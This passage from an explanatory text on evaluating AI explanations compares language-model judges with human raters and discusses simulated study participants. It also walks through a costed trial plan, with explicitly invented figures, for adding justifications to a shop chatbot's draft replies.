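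Adding information helped more. For mathematics, a model compared each justification with alternative answers to the same question and pointed out inconsistencies, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. This method did not work reliably on factual questions. For those, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim instead, and the rewritten justification marked the claims that were wrong or that Claude could not verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

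These gains fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to check. But the comparison leaves out simpler options. A system that has already produced several alternative answers could report how many agree. If Claude has checked every claim, users might do better with Claude's own answer than with a weaker model's annotated answer.

### Can language models replace human judges?

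One of the ten strategies in the *Usable XAI* survey is to use a language model instead of people to rate explanations. This makes large studies affordable, and most of the results above depend on it. How well it works depends on how closely the model's judgements match those of the intended readers.

Zhu and colleagues checked this with 19 undergraduates and 40 mathematics questions. Each student judged eight answers with justifications and eight different answers without them. They had up to four minutes per question and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers measured agreement between students and models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

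κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each call half of the answers correct, they will agree half of the time by chance. Agreeing 75 percent of the time would then give a kappa of 0.5.

| Judge | Accuracy without justification | Kappa with students | Accuracy with justification | Kappa with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 0.07 | 84.8% | 0.50 |
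| Model, after brief reasoning | 85.0% | 0.48 | 90.8% | 0.49 |
| Students | 83.6% | – | 80.9% | – |

A kappa of about 0.5 usually counts as moderate agreement, although the study calls it high. The models' judgements partly agree with the students', but a single model judgement is a poor substitute for a student's.

The students did slightly worse with justifications than without them. Each percentage comes from 152 judgements, so the difference is four judgements, far too few to show that the justifications did harm. The result does suggest that they weren't much help to people who could already solve the problems. The accuracy figures also can't show whether justifications saved time.

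When the model judges gave immediate verdicts, justifications raised their accuracy by almost 30 points, a benefit the students did not get. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the models reason before judging an answer without a justification, but asked for an immediate verdict when there was one, because these settings matched the students best. This choice is sensible, but it means the baseline reader and the second reader differ in whether they reason first as well as in whether they see the justification. The researchers also chose the settings using the same 40 questions, so nobody knows how well the match would hold on others.

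The students judged only mathematics, so the results on factual questions depend entirely on language models, which may know facts that an ordinary reader would have to look up.

Hong and Roth's experiment with GPT-4 gives more reason for caution. Explanations raised a weaker model judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The model judges worked on a larger set of questions, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. But on the questions that people also answered, each with two possible answers, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time.

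*ConSim* (2025) argues for simulated users, citing earlier work in which their results tended to correlate with those of human studies. It recommends them for large, cheap experiments that show where a human study would be worth the money. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete tasks with an AI agent, and concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human users.

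These positions are compatible, since a simulation could rank two designs correctly but misjudge how much either one helps. According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), researchers who make claims about people have to show that simulated answers match people's real answers. It notes that simulated answers also change with the persona in the prompt, the wording, the order of the options and the response format.

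Simulated participants may be most useful before the real study begins. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) generates 50 of them with different backgrounds and checks their reasoning to see whether they all understood a question as the researcher intended. Real participants then answer the improved question. If the simulation is wrong, the researcher loses a little time, but the study's results still come from people.

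### What a useful explanation has to beat

Orgad and colleagues propose criteria that depend on what someone will do with an explanation. The first four in the table are for developers who want to change a model, and the other three are for people who use its output to make decisions.

| Criterion | Question for the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Ordinary baselines | Does it work better than a new prompt or a little more training? |
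| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does changing the component it identifies have the predicted effect? |
| Generalisation | Does the finding hold for other inputs, models and training runs? |
| Specificity | Does this component explain the behaviour better than others do, and does changing it leave other abilities intact? |
| Task improvement | Do people make better or faster decisions? |
| Understandability | Can the intended reader follow it? |
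| Reliability | Does the same or a slightly different input produce a consistent explanation? |

For regulators, they would ask whether a method makes oversight cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment.

Comparison with ordinary baselines is probably the most neglected criterion and the easiest to apply. AxBench compared steering with prompting, and prompting performed better. Whether an explanation improves performance on a task also needs a separate test, because a correct clue may not lead to a better decision. In AuditBench, some tools supplied relevant evidence, but the investigator still missed the fault.

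An explanation must be understandable and reliable to be useful, but these qualities are not enough. A chatbot that ended every reply with "This answer follows our policy" would be easy to understand and perfectly consistent, but it would help nobody. Evaluators can use these criteria to rule out bad explanations before they pay for a study of people's decisions.

### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose the shop is considering a feature that adds a written justification to each of the chatbot's draft replies, to help an employee decide whether to send the draft or rewrite it. The feature is worth having if it improves those decisions enough to justify its cost.

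The shop should first collect real questions from customers and have experienced staff establish the correct answers. It should then randomly assign employees to one of four groups. The first group sees only the draft, and the second sees the draft with a written justification. The third sees the draft with the relevant policy passage, which is a simpler alternative to the justification, and the fourth sees the draft with both. Without the third group, the shop could easily credit the justification with a benefit that came from the policy.

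Testing the instructions on a few simulated participants before the trial could show which ones are confusing. The results should come from employees doing their normal work, with the chatbot making mistakes at its usual rate.

The shop also needs to set the costs in advance. In this example, sending a wrong reply costs €50 in complaints and corrections, rewriting a draft costs €5, and an employee's time costs €0.50 a minute:

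total cost = €50 × wrong replies sent + €5 × drafts rewritten + €0.50 × minutes spent checking

The table shows invented results. Each group has 1,000 drafts, and 100 of them are wrong. A decision is correct if the employee sends a right draft or rewrites a wrong one.

| What the employee sees | Wrong drafts sent | Right drafts rewritten | Minutes per draft | Correct decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
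| Draft only | 70 | 45 | 0.5 | 88.5% | €4,125 |
| Draft and justification | 75 | 18 | 0.8 | 90.7% | €4,365 |
| Draft and policy passage | 45 | 36 | 1.0 | 91.9% | €3,205 |
| All three | 42 | 30 | 1.4 | 92.8% | €3,240 |

Employees make more correct decisions with the justification, whether or not they also see the passage. But showing the justification alone raises the total cost, because employees send more wrong drafts and spend longer checking. When employees already have the passage, adding the justification helps them catch three more errors, but the extra reading time costs slightly more than catching those errors saves. The shop should therefore show only the passage.

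This conclusion depends on the cost of an error. Adding the justification to the passage costs €200 more in time and saves €15 in rewriting, so it is worthwhile only if the three additional errors it catches would have cost more than €185 in total, or about €62 per wrong reply. A bank or a hospital might reach the opposite decision from the same results.

The trial also has to be large enough. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases needed in each group is:

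*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two groups' error rates and *d* is the difference between those rates. This sample size gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Employees with only the draft send 70 percent of the wrong drafts, and those who also have the passage send 45 percent. To detect that difference, the shop needs about 63 wrong drafts in each group. If one draft in ten is wrong, that means 630 drafts per group, or 1,260 in total. Detecting a difference between 45 and 42 percent would take about 4,400 wrong drafts per group. The real numbers would be higher, because each employee judges many drafts and those judgements are not independent.

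The shop could reduce the number of drafts the trial needs by planting extra errors, but employees who see many mistakes may become more suspicious than in normal work. A reasonable compromise is to plant errors in a pilot, drop the options that clearly don't help, and test the rest at the normal error rate. If the trial can't distinguish the last two options, the shop should choose the one that takes less time.

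The company should repeat the measurement a few months later, because employees who find that most drafts are right may stop opening the policy passage. The feature would then no longer prevent errors.
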